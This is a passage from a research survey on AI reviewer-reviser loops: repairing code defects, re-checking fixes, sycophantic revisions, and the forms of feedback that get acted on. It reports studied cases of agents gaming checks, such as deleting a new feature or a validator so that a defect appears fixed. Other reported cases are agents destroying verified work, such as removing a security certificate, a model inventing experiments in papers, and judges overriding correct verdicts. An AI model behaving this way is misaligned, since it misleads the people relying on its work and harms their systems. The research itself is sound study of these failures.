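|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% | 70% |
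| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% | 85% |

All three models were therefore much better at repairing a defect once they knew where it was and what the rule required. GitHub Copilot had no special instructions about the projects' rules, and models given its reviews did not do significantly better than models working alone. The result was similar for critiques written without the marking scheme in the experiments by Yen and colleagues.

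These results come from nearly ideal findings, since the checker could detect all 31 planted defects. Wynter's company also sells the checker, and agents that used it could have a second session. The large gains are good evidence that current agents can act on precise findings, but not that the checker would find as many defects in other projects.

Working alone, Fable removed the new feature in 44 of 125 runs. If Wynter had checked only whether the defects were gone, Fable's success rate would have been 80% instead of 45%. When given findings but no warning against deletion, Fable still removed the feature in 17 runs. With the warning, it never did, but some of its rewritten code failed to compile. The agents had no compiler with which to catch these errors.

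Even the deletion warning missed some cases. Across all versions of the experiment, 21 apparent repairs in Python kept the file but deleted the behaviour the pull request was supposed to add. The offending code was a validator, a function that checks data, and its location in the program broke a project rule. Deleting it satisfied the rule but left the data unchecked.

### A closed comment is not a repaired defect

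Some researchers measure success by whether a review thread is resolved. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), for example, calculates the share of AI-written review comments that developers resolved. This is useful for studying how developers deal with comments, but it does not measure how many defects they fixed. A developer may resolve a thread because they disagree with the comment or want to clear the page. GitHub's Copilot can also resolve comments automatically, and GitHub has not published how it does this.

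Alenezi uses a short example to show what can go wrong. A function called `parse_quantity` reads a quantity from text and should reject every number that is not positive. A reviewer notices that it accepts −3. Four edits follow:

| Version | Edit | Is the defect still there? | Have the commented lines changed? | Test with −3 | Tests with −3, 0 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Yes | No | Fails | Fail |
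| 1 | Someone reformats the code | Yes | Yes | Fails | Fail |
| 2 | A new condition rejects negative numbers | Yes, for zero | Yes | Passes | Fail |
| 3 | A helper function rejects zero and negative numbers | No | Yes | Passes | Pass |
| 4 | An edit to the helper lets zero through again | Yes, for zero | Yes | Passes | Fail |

"Fail" in the last column means at least one of the three tests fails. The test with 7 checks that the function still accepts valid quantities, since a function that rejected everything would pass the other two.

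A program that treats changed lines as proof of a repair would close the comment at version 1, when only the layout has changed. A program that tests only the reviewer's example would close it at version 2, although the function still accepts zero. A program that requires all three tests to pass would keep the comment open until version 3. If nobody runs the tests again after that, the comment stays closed even though the defect returns at version 4.

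The last edit is especially easy to miss because it may not touch `parse_quantity` at all. The correct and incorrect versions of the helper could differ only in whether they use `n < 0` or `n <= 0`. Chen and colleagues found the same kind of regression in research reports, where later revisions undid changes that a user had requested earlier.

### How REVAL decides when to test again

The safest approach is to run all the tests for every comment after every edit. Alenezi's method, REVAL, tries to reach the same conclusions with fewer test runs. It treats each criticism as a *concern* that stays on record after the first repair, and stores the following information about it:

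- what the reviewer wanted and which lines the comment referred to
- a set of executable checks, such as the tests with −3, 0 and 7
- the result of those checks and the version on which they ran
- the code on which that result depended, called the *footprint*

REVAL finds the footprint by tracking which functions run during the checks. The footprint also includes the settings those functions read and the list of names defined in each file involved. It includes the names because a new function can replace one the program was using, even if no existing line changes.

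If *a* is the version on which the checks last ran, *t* the new version and *F* the footprint, the rule is:

keep the old result if text of *u* in version *t* = text of *u* in version *a*, for every piece of code *u* in *F*

Otherwise REVAL runs the checks again. The concern counts as fixed if all the checks pass and as present if any of them fails. If a check cannot run, perhaps because someone has renamed the function, the status is undetermined and REVAL tries again on every new version.

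In the quantity example, the first three edits all change `parse_quantity`, so REVAL runs the checks each time. At version 3, the checks also execute the helper, so it becomes part of the footprint. When someone edits the helper at version 4, REVAL runs the checks again and reopens the concern. An edit to an unrelated function would not trigger any checks.

Alenezi proves that this rule gives the same answers as rerunning the checks every time, provided that the checks always give the same result on the same code and the footprint contains everything that can affect that result. Code that depends on the time, random numbers or outside files can break these conditions, so Alenezi recommends checking such code more often. The proof does not cover whether the checks are good enough. If a concern's only test is the one with −3, REVAL will repeat the mistake of accepting zero every time.

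### How well REVAL worked

Alenezi tested the method on 441 artificial histories built from 12 kinds of defect in small Python programs. Each history was a scripted series of edits, such as a partial fix followed by a full one, or a full fix that a later edit broke. A hidden set of six or seven tests determined whether the defect was really present after each edit. The main measure was:

false-resolution rate = present defects labelled as fixed ÷ all present defects

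Both counts cover every version, so a defect that remains through three versions counts three times. A recurrence is a version in which a defect is present again after a full repair.

| Method | False-resolution rate | Recurrences found | Test runs per concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat changed lines as a repair | 72.9% | 5% | 0 |
| Three checks, stop after the first success | 30% | 0% | 3.5 |
| REVAL with the reviewer's example only | 37% | 45% | 1.9 |
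| REVAL with three checks | 11% | 80.4% | 5.7 |
| Three checks on every version | 11% | 80.4% | 8.7 |

REVAL with three checks always gave the same verdict as complete rechecking, with 34% fewer test runs. The table also shows that rerunning checks and having good checks are both necessary. Using three checks but stopping after the first success missed every recurrence. REVAL with a single check accepted every partial fix, because Alenezi wrote the partial fixes to pass the reviewer's example.

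The 72.9% depends on the mixture of edits that Alenezi chose, including 194 cases in which the code had changed only in appearance, so it does not estimate how often changed lines mislead people on GitHub. It is still a strong reason for caution about using changed lines to judge whether a defect has been fixed. In 137 of the 631 cases where a defect was present, no edit had yet touched the code in question, and the method gave the right answer. In the remaining 494, it gave the wrong answer 93% of the time.

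REVAL also saves more when many edits are unrelated to the concern, and nothing when every edit touches the footprint. But in these tiny programs it took 3.3 times as long as rerunning everything, because tracking the footprint took longer than running the tests. Alenezi estimates that it would save time once a single test takes more than about 0.42 milliseconds, which most tests in real projects probably do.

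### What a check can miss

The three checks in the main experiment had an unfair advantage, because two of them came from the same hidden tests used to determine whether the defect was present. In practice, someone has to write the checks from the review comment. Alenezi therefore had one AI agent write three checks for each kind of defect from only the comment and the original code. Another agent, working separately, wrote a longer set of tests as the new standard for whether the defect was present.

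In this version, REVAL found 88.3% of recurrences and had a false-resolution rate of 13%. This is encouraging, but the false-resolution rate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 26%. Some checks missed a closely related case, such as an empty list of a different type. In other cases, the comment was unclear. The new standard and the original hidden tests differed on 92 of 1,284 verdicts, partly because they were based on different interpretations of the comments. Alenezi suggests asking the reviewer to confirm the checks before anyone relies on them, but has not tested this.

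In one case from Wynter's experiment, an incomplete check misled a real agent. A pull request changed a function so that it needed an extra piece of information, but four other places in the program still called it the old way. The checker reported only one of the four. In four out of five runs, Haiku corrected that call and stopped, and the checker reported no remaining problems. Without the checker, Haiku had repaired the defect in all five runs. The two larger models instead gave the extra information a default value, which made all four calls work again.

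Alenezi has published a plan for testing REVAL on real pull requests, where reviewers' concerns are often harder to express as tests. A reviewer may object that code is difficult to read or that a design will be hard to maintain, and a program cannot check either objection by running the code. For those comments, someone still has to compare the revised code with what the reviewer asked for, and check again if later edits change that code.

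## When does following a critique make the work worse?

Reviewers sometimes report problems that don't exist, and a reviser that follows every comment will then damage correct work. *CRJudgeBench* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which developers rejected 56.3% of 31,073 reviews by CodeRabbit, an AI code reviewer. Developers also rejected comments that were redundant or outside the scope of the change, so not all of the rejected reviews were wrong.

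A mistaken critique can look authoritative. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a puzzle about placing as many bishops as possible on a chessboard, with a limit on how many can share a diagonal. The reviewer stated a general formula without justifying it, and the formula gave 42 instead of the correct answer, 38.

### False reversals and missed corrections

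*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) defines two errors. A *false reversal* occurs when mistaken criticism leads an agent to break something that was right. A *missed correction* occurs when a defect remains after valid criticism, whether the agent ignored the criticism or tried and failed to fix the defect.

An agent can avoid every false reversal by ignoring all criticism, so Bui averages the two success rates:

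balanced accuracy = (share of correct work that survives mistaken criticism + share of defects fixed after valid criticism) ÷ 2

An agent that ignores all critique scores 50%. An agent that follows all of it gets the same score if it fixes every real defect but breaks everything the critic wrongly attacks.

The two systems that Yang and colleagues compared have almost the same balanced accuracy. The pipeline, which resisted 92% of false alarms, scores 49%, and the group, which resisted 71%, scores 50%. But balanced accuracy doesn't account for how often warnings are correct. Most of them were, and the group was much better at acting on those, so it gained more than twice as many right answers per warning.

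### When is it best to follow every critique?

The following numbers are invented. A reviewer criticises 80% of wrong drafts and 20% of correct ones. Acting on a valid criticism fixes the draft half the time, and acting on a mistaken one spoils it 60% of the time. A more careful reviser checks each criticism first and acts on 80% of the valid ones and 25% of the mistaken ones. The last two columns show the change in the number of correct drafts per 1,000.

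| Drafts right at the start | Criticisms that are valid | Follow every criticism | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | +244 | +215 |
| 60% | 73% | +88 | +110 |
| 90% | 31% | −68 | +5 |

Following every critique works best when most drafts are wrong, because an agent that checks critiques first rejects some good advice. But when 90% of drafts are right, following every critique is worse than having no reviewer. The reviewer is equally skilled in all three rows, but its precision falls because there are fewer wrong drafts to find.

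*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) calculates the same effect from the measured error rates of AI reviewers on short functions. If 30% of the functions were defective, 12.1% of the reviewers' rejections would be of correct code, rising to 34.7% if only 10% were defective.

The break-even point also depends on how costly each error is. As before, *r* is the repair rate after valid criticism and *h* the share of mistaken criticisms that spoil a right draft. If spoiling a right draft costs *C* times as much as fixing a wrong one gains, following every criticism pays off only above this precision:

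break-even precision = *C* × *h* ÷ (*C* × *h* + *r*)

In the invented example, the reviewer would need a precision of 55% if the two errors matter equally. If spoiling a correct draft is ten times as bad as the other error, as it might be for software already in use, the reviewer would need a precision of 92%.

### How often does false criticism spoil correct work?

Language models tend to agree with users even when this makes their answers less accurate. Researchers call this *sycophancy*. Training on human preferences encourages it, because people often reward agreement.

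In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would damage correct work after a false accusation. Each of the 365 tasks began with correct work that the agent had either inherited or just completed. A message or file then blamed that work for a later problem. The agent could find evidence supporting the work, but not enough to settle the matter, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for more information. To measure damage, the researchers replayed a fixed set of events, such as 60 secure connections to a website, and counted how many failed.

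The table shows six of the 14 models.

| Model | Accepted the blame | Damaged the work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.0% | 23.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.0% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.1% |

Opus 5 damaged the work more than twice as often as it accepted the blame. In 59% of its damaging runs, it had cited the evidence for the existing work before changing it. Models in Feedback Friction agreed with critiques but failed to act on them, whereas here models acted on critiques they didn't agree with. In one task, an infrastructure lead blamed a website's approved security certificate for a fault. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that no replacement existed and that removing the certificate would disable secure connections, but it removed the certificate anyway.

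Telling a model it is wrong, without giving evidence, can be enough to make it reverse a correct judgment. Bui had five Gemini models judge whether code met each of its requirements, then told them they were wrong without naming a failing case. The models reversed 12.2% of their correct judgments that a requirement was met. Their confidence fell by about as much on satisfied requirements as on unsatisfied ones, so the complaint did not help them find real defects. On difficult academic questions, the rate of false reversals ranged from 7.5% for Gemini 4.0 Argon to 70.2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

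False criticism does more damage when it comes with an argument. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-27B on 300 multiple-choice questions that the model had answered correctly in all seven preliminary tests. When a note after the answer options named a wrong answer, the error rate rose from about 1% to 22%. Adding a persuasive but false explanation raised it to 40%, and to 67% when the note and explanation came before the question. The model saw this advice before it answered, so the test is more like including a critique in the prompt for a new attempt than challenging a finished answer.

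Models may also abandon a correct answer without adopting the critic's. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a user insisted on a wrong answer to a model that had all the evidence it needed. Accuracy fell by 32.9 points for Nemotron and 12.6 for gpt-oss. Of 468 correct answers, gpt-oss lost 67. It adopted the user's answer in 19 of those cases and declined to answer in 34, so an experiment that counted only agreement with the user would have missed most of the lost answers.

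Bad advice at the start of a task has similar effects. In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) added plausible but wrong suggestions to the instructions for existing benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 67.4% to 36.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8's fell only from 67.9% to 61.7%. Warning the models about misleading suggestions helped only partly.

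### Resisting bad criticism without ignoring good criticism

Simply telling a model to stand firm also makes it reject valid criticism. Bui tested this on 476 questions, half with a mistaken hint about a correct answer and half with a valid hint about a wrong one. Stronger instructions not to change answers led the models to resist more of the mistaken hints but also to reject more of the valid ones.

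Reminding a model of its earlier reasoning has the same drawback of making correct advice less effective. When Ni put the model's own correct solution back into the prompt, wrong advice did much less harm. But when the first solution was wrong, putting it back meant that a short, correct note fixed only 23% of answers, down from 80%.

Bui proposes instead that the agent record its main claims, the evidence for each and its confidence in each before it reads the criticism. If the agent was confident about the point being criticized, it tests a specific complaint; if the complaint is vague, it keeps the work and asks which case failed. If the agent was unsure, it fixes the problem when the complaint is specific and asks a question when it is vague. The table shows results for the five models, each of which had to defend or repair 15 correct drafts and five flawed ones.

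| When the agent wrote the record | Correct drafts spoiled | Flawed drafts fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 54.7% | 96% |
| After reading the complaint | 45.3% | 96% |
| Before reading the complaint | 12.0% | 92% |

Most of the difference came from when the record was written. A record written after the complaint was too late to preserve an independent judgment. When the criticism was good, successful fixes fell by only one case out of 25, so the true drop could be larger or close to zero.

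The strongest model, Gemini 4.0 Argon, hardly benefited. It spoiled none of its 15 correct drafts without a record and one with a record. On the academic questions, the record lowered its final accuracy from 68.1% to 63.8%. The method may mainly help models that give in easily. Bui also tested only Gemini models, mostly with short simulated complaints, whereas a real review often mixes valid and mistaken points.

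Mao and colleagues required new, checkable evidence before an agent could undo verified work. For two models, this cut the share of damaging runs from 41.9% to 13.2%. Blocking irreversible actions when the conversation showed signs of a false confession or ignored evidence cut it to 10.8%. Every accusation in the experiment was false, so it didn't measure how many valid corrections these safeguards would block.

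### When another round makes things worse

Even a reviser that usually improves a draft can do harm if it keeps going. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) describes a loop that revises every draft in every round, where repairs and damage balance as they do in Zhang's formula for self-revision. If each round repairs a share α of the wrong drafts and spoils a share β of the right ones, the share of right drafts stops changing once it reaches α ÷ (α + β). With α at 30% and β at 10%, this is 75%. After two rounds at those rates, a set of drafts that starts at 50% right rises to 66%, while one that starts at 90% falls to about 80%.

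With these fixed rates, quality moves steadily towards 75% from above or below. It can rise and then fall only if the rates change between rounds. They plausibly do, because early rounds fix the easy defects and leave the hard ones, so α falls.

*Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori, 2026) reports a rise and fall of this kind. Four agents listed the limitations of scientific papers. A judge model scored the lists and gave feedback, and the agents rewrote them. The table shows the average of the scores out of 10 for depth, originality, actionability and topic coverage, with GPT-4o mini in every role.

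| Agent's task | No feedback | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract limitations the paper mentions | 6.5 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Find flaws in the method | 8.0 | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Criticise as a peer reviewer | 8.0 | 8.3 | 7.9 |
| Compare with related papers | 7.8 | 8.5 | 8.4 |

Only the agent with the lowest initial score kept improving. The others lost 0.1 to 0.5 points in the second round, and two ended slightly below where they had started. The drops were small, but the judge also wrote the feedback, so the agents did worse by the standard they were trying to meet.

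A smaller model, Llama 3 8B, became more precise but less thorough after feedback. The share of the limitations it listed that matched a reference list rose from 36.6% to 44.8%, while the share of the reference list that it found fell from 66.5% to 53.8%. Al Azher and colleagues attribute this to the model refining its existing points instead of looking for new ones. This change might suit an author who wants a short list of likely problems, but not a reviewer who wants to miss as few as possible.

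Without outside feedback, even a second round of self-revision may be pointless. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that revising again after the first pass added little information, and it recommends using the computing time for fresh attempts or outside checks.

### Did the papers in Review Arcade improve?

A revision can also raise a reviewer's score without improving the work. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) applied ten rounds of automated review and editing to 984 papers submitted to a leading language-technology conference. As a baseline, they had the unedited papers reviewed repeatedly.

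| What the editing model could do | Score rose | Score stayed the same | Score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Make superficial edits only | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| Make any change that might win acceptance, including inventing evidence | 36% | 36% | 28% |

In the study, scores rose for up to 35% of papers after superficial editing. But 27% scored higher with no edits because the reviewer was inconsistent, so the editing added only about nine percentage points. The average gain was real but small, at 0.2 standard deviations.

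Some papers may have improved. The superficial edits mostly clarified or reorganised the text, and in *APRES* experts preferred the rewritten papers even though the rewrites added no new evidence. However, no person reviewed the edited papers in Review Arcade, and the automated scores are a poor substitute. On average, the reviewing model's scores were further from the human scores than if every paper had simply been given 2.5 out of 5.

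The last row of the table is a stronger reason for doubt. When allowed to invent evidence, the model mostly added descriptions of new experiments or comparisons, which it can't have run because it could only edit text. Fabrication makes a paper worse, but the average score still rose slightly. Hatzel and colleagues leave open whether the higher scores reflect better papers.

### Reviewing the review

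A second model could check each critique before the reviser sees it, but most models approve far too many wrong ones. Pan and colleagues gave models 359 comments on real code changes, 130 of them wrong, and let them search the project for evidence. Claude Opus 5 caught 11.5% of the wrong comments, and GLM-5.3, the best general model, caught 20.8%. Sentinel, a model trained for the task, caught 37.7% and still accepted 98.7% of the valid comments.

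If a developer kept only the comments that GLM-5.3 approved, the share of valid ones would rise from 64% to 69%. Using Sentinel instead would raise it to 74%. Most of the wrong comments were altered versions of valid ones, for example with their meaning reversed or attached to the wrong code, so wrong comments that arise in practice may be easier or harder to spot.

In *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026), a critic challenges the review instead of simply approving or rejecting it. The reviewer and critic exchange comments until they agree, for up to five rounds. The main agent edits the code only after this exchange ends, and the new version goes through the same process.

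Adversarial Review solved 87% of 105 programming tasks, compared with 77% for a single reviewer and 82% for MARS, a system with three reviewers and a fourth agent that combines their reviews. The comparison with the single reviewer doesn't isolate the critic's effect, because the main agent could edit only once after a single review but repeatedly under Adversarial Review.

The method did worst when Qiu and Gill compared its reviews of 100 real code changes with human reviewers' comments. It scored 0.457 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, while a single reviewer scored 0.495. In one case, the critic pointed out a real bug in code the reviewer had approved. The reviewer replied confidently but cited no code, and the critic gave in, so the final review left out the bug. In another, the critic endorsed the reviewer's doubtful concerns and added one of its own.

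Qiu and Gill changed the critic's instructions so that it had to agree, disagree and cite contradicting code, or raise a concern without such evidence. If the critic raised a concern, the reviewer had to cite code that confirmed or refuted the disputed point. This raised the score to 0.533, the highest of the methods they tested. They found the failures and tested the remedy on the same 100 changes, so the gain could be smaller on new ones.

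Feng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PEAR*, keep a record of which critiques agents accept. Several agents answer a question and criticise one another's answers. Each agent that receives a critique marks it "accept" or "reject" as it revises its answer. A program then updates the influence score of the agent that wrote the critique:

new influence = β × old influence + (1 − β) × share of its latest critiques that others accepted

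Here β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the past counts. In the next round, the program tends to send fewer critiques from agents with high influence. It is also more likely to send critiques from confident agents to uncertain agents that gave a different answer. Accuracy on tests of mathematics and knowledge was up to 9.0 points higher than with the best competing debate method.

It makes sense to restrict the agents whose critiques others accept most often, because a persuasive agent with a wrong answer could mislead the whole group. Acceptance shows only that a critique was persuasive, so a high acceptance rate in a review loop is not evidence that the reviewer is right.

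Access to evidence doesn't fully protect a checker from outside influence either. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) studied judge models that could investigate an agent's work themselves. When the prompt hinted at a verdict, the strongest judges often reached the right conclusion and then overrode it to agree with the hint. Bui's results suggest that it helps if the checker records its own assessment before reading the reviewer's. Models judging code reversed 12.2% of their correct judgments that a requirement was met after receiving a complaint. That fell to 0.02% when they recorded their judgments first and had a rule for when to stand by them.

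When mistakes would be serious, people can settle disputes over critiques. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a system in which authors can contest an AI agent's findings about their code. One agent tests the authors' explanation against the code and data, and another independently reviews the evidence and recommends whether to close the issue. Human reviewers make the final decision.

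## Which forms of critique are most likely to be acted on?

A correct critique can still be hard to act on. The reviser may have to find the faulty passage, guess what would count as a fix, or pick out the one serious problem among twenty comments. A developer can address all three difficulties without switching to a better reviewer.

A few small experiments that vary the form of a critique for an AI reviser suggest that a critique helps most when it supplies something the reviser could not easily work out, and that formatting matters much less. Most of the large studies are less relevant to review loops because they follow people who receive comments from AI tools. They also usually observe comments that already differ in many ways, rather than varying their form.

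### Location and proposed changes

*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (Lamberti, 2026) tested seven models on 36 scripts in the statistics language R, each with two to five planted flaws. The scripts ranged from under 10 lines to over 1,000. The models received the same requested changes either as a plain list of goals, such as computing a mean instead of a median, or as comments that each gave a line number and quoted the faulty code.

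The attached comments raised the share of fully correct scripts by 24% to 46% for four of the five open-weight models. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 wrote shorter answers, which made edits to files longer than 100 lines 20% and 46% cheaper, respectively.

In 112 of 129 cases, the attached comments also included the exact replacement code, so the main comparison doesn't separate the effect of location from the effect of a proposed change. A follow-up experiment separated the two and found that the gains came from the format, mostly the quoted code, and not from the wording. When a comment pointed to the wrong code, the models followed it and made many more mistakes.

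Ray and Goyal (2026) found almost the opposite in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*. Two small models played 50 text adventure games by writing plans of up to four commands, such as going east, opening a chest and taking a spork. If the game rejected a command, for example because the chest was already open, the model received feedback and could try again, up to four attempts in all.

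| Feedback after a rejected command | Games won, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games won, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error message | 28% | 16% |
| Location and rejected command, in named fields | 36% | 18% |
| Location, rejected command and valid alternatives, in prose | 70% | 58% |
| Location, rejected command and valid alternatives, in named fields | 72% | 58% |

Nearly all of the gain came from the list of up to 12 commands that the game would have accepted at that point. Including the location added little. Models won no more games with feedback in named fields than with feedback in prose, though they needed somewhat fewer attempts with named fields. More attempts did not make up for poor feedback in a test on 15 of the games, where models that saw only the error message won no more games with eight attempts than with four.

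The two experiments are compatible because the models lacked different information. Ray and Goyal's ordinary error message already gave the position of the bad command, and the prompt included the rejected plan, so the location field added nothing new. The model still didn't know what the game would accept. Lamberti's plain list stated what the reviewer wanted, but the models had to find the right line among hundreds.

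The list of alternatives also gave the agent an unusual amount of help. In a game that takes two steps to win, a list of a dozen valid commands nearly reveals the answer. A reviewer of a research report can rarely list every acceptable revision.

### What developers do with AI comments

The evidence on people is mostly observational. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, used language models to judge whether 5,652 review comments on GitHub had led to changes in the code. They compared human reviewers with four AI tools, two that attached comments to particular lines and two that reviewed a whole file at a time.

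| Source of the comments | Attached to | All comments that led to a change | Valid comments that led to a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | Lines | 60.0% | 79% |
| ai-pr-reviewer (CodeRabbit) | Lines | 19.2% | 26% |
| ai-codereviewer | Lines | 6.5% | 7% |
| ChatGPT-CodeReview | File | 4.2% | 7% |
| code-review-gpt | File | 0.9% | 1% |

A *valid* comment here contains at least one specific suggestion, right or wrong. The paper's discussion describes the 60% and the range of 0.9% to 19.2% as shares of valid comments, but its results table shows they are shares of all comments. The last column is calculated from the paper's other tables and leaves out cases with an unclear outcome.

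Sun and colleagues conclude that comments on particular lines work better than comments on whole files. The last column makes that less certain, because ai-codereviewer and ChatGPT-CodeReview have about the same rate once empty and overly general comments are excluded. CodeRabbit's tool leads by a wide margin, but it had over 400 words of instructions telling it to avoid generalities, while ChatGPT-CodeReview had a short, generic prompt. The tools ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the rates are weak evidence about current reviewers.

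There is more consistent evidence that developers act more often on comments that include proposed code. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* examined how developers resolved 54,791 AI review comments. They acted on 75.5% of comments with a code suggestion they could apply directly, compared with 64.6% of those without one. A code suggestion was the strongest predictor of resolution in the study, and comments with one had 62% higher odds of being resolved when the other measured features were equal. Sun and colleagues also found that AI comments consisting mostly of code led to a change 23.2% of the time, compared with 4.2% for those with no code.

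Reviewers probably offer code more often when the fix is simple, which would produce the same pattern even if the code itself made no difference. The model also predicted resolution poorly from the measured features, scoring 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Specificity

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on human peer reviewers revising their reviews for the 2025 ICLR conference. An AI system checked about half of the 44,831 reviews, chosen at random, for vague comments, questions that the submitted paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. It sent the reviewer three or four suggestions on average, which the reviewer could ignore.

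Reviewers updated 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of reviews in the control group. The 26.6% excludes reviews that were selected for feedback but received none, mostly because they were already well written, so the comparison slightly overstates the effect. Even if reviewers had updated none of those, the rate for the whole selected group would be 22.4%, so the feedback clearly had an effect.

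Some reviewers copied the AI's text into their reviews. One had complained that a paper covered only image classification. The AI suggested asking how the method might work for object detection and what difficulties would arise, and the reviewer pasted in both questions. Ready-made text seems to help human reviewers in much the same way as ready-made code helps programmers.

Two researchers compared 100 reviews whose writers had used most of the suggestions with the original versions, without knowing which was which, and preferred the updated version 89% of the time. There is much less evidence that specific reviews led to better papers. Authors' replies were 6% longer when the reviewer had been selected to receive feedback, and the small difference in acceptance rates was not statistically significant. Thakkar and colleagues did not measure whether authors changed their papers more.

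The closest evidence on how specificity affects AI revisers comes from Wynter's experiment with planted defects. Precise findings at least roughly doubled the repair rate, while GitHub Copilot's reviews made no significant difference. However, Copilot did not know the projects' rules, so the two sets of feedback differed in which problems they identified as well as in how precisely they described them. In *FeedbackEval*, by Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025), code repair became much worse when the prompt left out cues such as docstrings, which briefly describe what a piece of code should do. This suggests that a reviser needs to know what the code is for as well as what is wrong with it.

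### Length and number of items

People are slightly less likely to act on long comments. In *Go Home Copilot*, comments that developers acted on had a median length of 356 characters, compared with 405 for the rest. The difference was negligible for comments on style and structure but larger for comments on faulty behaviour, perhaps because the longer ones described harder problems.

Length alone doesn't seem to make an AI reviser less likely to act on a critique. Lamberti's attached comments lengthened the request but still improved the results, because the extra text included the code the model had to find. Nobody appears to have tested AI revisers on longer and shorter critiques that contain the same information.

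The ICLR reviewers who updated their reviews took up 69.3% of the suggestions they received, and a larger share when they received fewer. This is weaker evidence for short lists than it seems, because Thakkar and colleagues randomised who received feedback but not how many suggestions each review got, and poor reviews probably got more. Short lists also make a high percentage easier to reach. A reviewer who gets one suggestion and updates the review because of it scores 100%, while one who gets four and uses two scores 50% despite making more improvements.

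Reviewers took up only 17.7% of the 69,836 suggestions. Topic made little difference, with rates between 14% and 18% for all five types.

Sun and colleagues suspect that getting a large number of automatic comments makes developers less willing to respond. With ChatGPT-CodeReview, 12.8% of valid comments led to a change in projects that restricted when the tool ran, compared with 6.8% in projects where it ran on everything. But developers who choose when to request a review are also likely to be more interested in the result.

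Fatigue from long lists may be less of a problem for AI revisers. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on research reports, several requests in one message worked better than one, although the lists were fairly short.

### Evidence and explanations

Explanations have a small and mixed association with whether developers act on a comment. In *Go Home Copilot*, comments that cited a rule, a benefit or an example were acted on slightly more often than others. Comments with no explanation were acted on most often, at 83.7%, but there were only 653 of them and most concerned easy matters such as names and documentation. The rate was 71.7% for comments with two types of explanation and 65% for those with four or more.

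The researchers also read 470 discussions of comments that were still marked unresolved. In 112, the developer explained that the code was deliberate, and in 67 the suggestion was wrong. Better wording would not have led developers to act on most of those comments. In another 114, the developer had accepted the comment but hadn't closed the thread, so the resolution rate misses some repairs.

No experiment in this group isolates the effect of evidence on an AI reviser. In the closest, Ni's study of misleading advice, a persuasive explanation made the model more likely to follow wrong advice. Evidence is safer when the reviser can check it, for example by looking up a figure or running a failing test.

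### Learning from authors' replies

A developer can train a reviewer on comments that people found useful, rather than choosing these features by hand. In *GOODPOINT*, Mun, Jung and colleagues (2026) did this with about 19,000 ICLR papers and the public discussions between their reviewers and authors.

GPT-4.1 split each review into separate comments, matched them with the authors' replies and gave each comment two labels. A comment is *valid* if the authors agreed with it. It counts as *acted on* if they promised to revise the paper or said they would deal with the point in future work. Pointing to something already in the paper, or accepting the comment without promising a change, does not count. A comment is successful only if it has both labels:

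success = valid × acted on

Each label is 0 or 1. People who checked the labels agreed with about 94% of them.

Mun and colleagues first trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to reproduce successful comments. They then used *direct preference optimisation*, which shows a model a better and a worse answer to the same prompt and makes the better one relatively more likely. In some pairs, the better review had more successful comments than the worse one. In others, the worse answer was a successful comment that GPT-5 mini had rewritten to be generic, vague, inaccurate, trivial or rude.

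To estimate success on new papers, the researchers trained another model to predict authors' replies and excluded comments with low quality scores. Thirteen researchers also judged comments on their own papers.

| Reviewer | Comments per paper | Predicted success | Authors agreed | Authors would act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 20.9 | 8.0% | 41.5% | 32.3% |
| GoodPoint, both stages | 5.7 | 14.7% | 58.1% | 40.3% |
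| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.8 | 37.9% | 72.3% | 56.9% |

Training raised predicted success by 84% in relative terms, but the trained model still scored far below Gemini 3 Flash, and GPT-5.2 reached 45.8%. The quality filter also checked for several of the traits the model had learned in the second stage, which probably raised GoodPoint's score.

The authors' own judgments are better evidence. They found GoodPoint's comments significantly more specific and more helpful than the untrained model's. GoodPoint also scored higher on agreement and intended action, but these differences were not statistically significant, with only about 60 comments per model.

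After the first stage of training alone, 13.8% of the model's comments matched points that several human reviewers had raised and the authors had accepted, up from 6.9% before training. The share was 13.0% for GPT-5.2. The small model had become more selective, though it still found fewer of those points than GPT-5.2 did.

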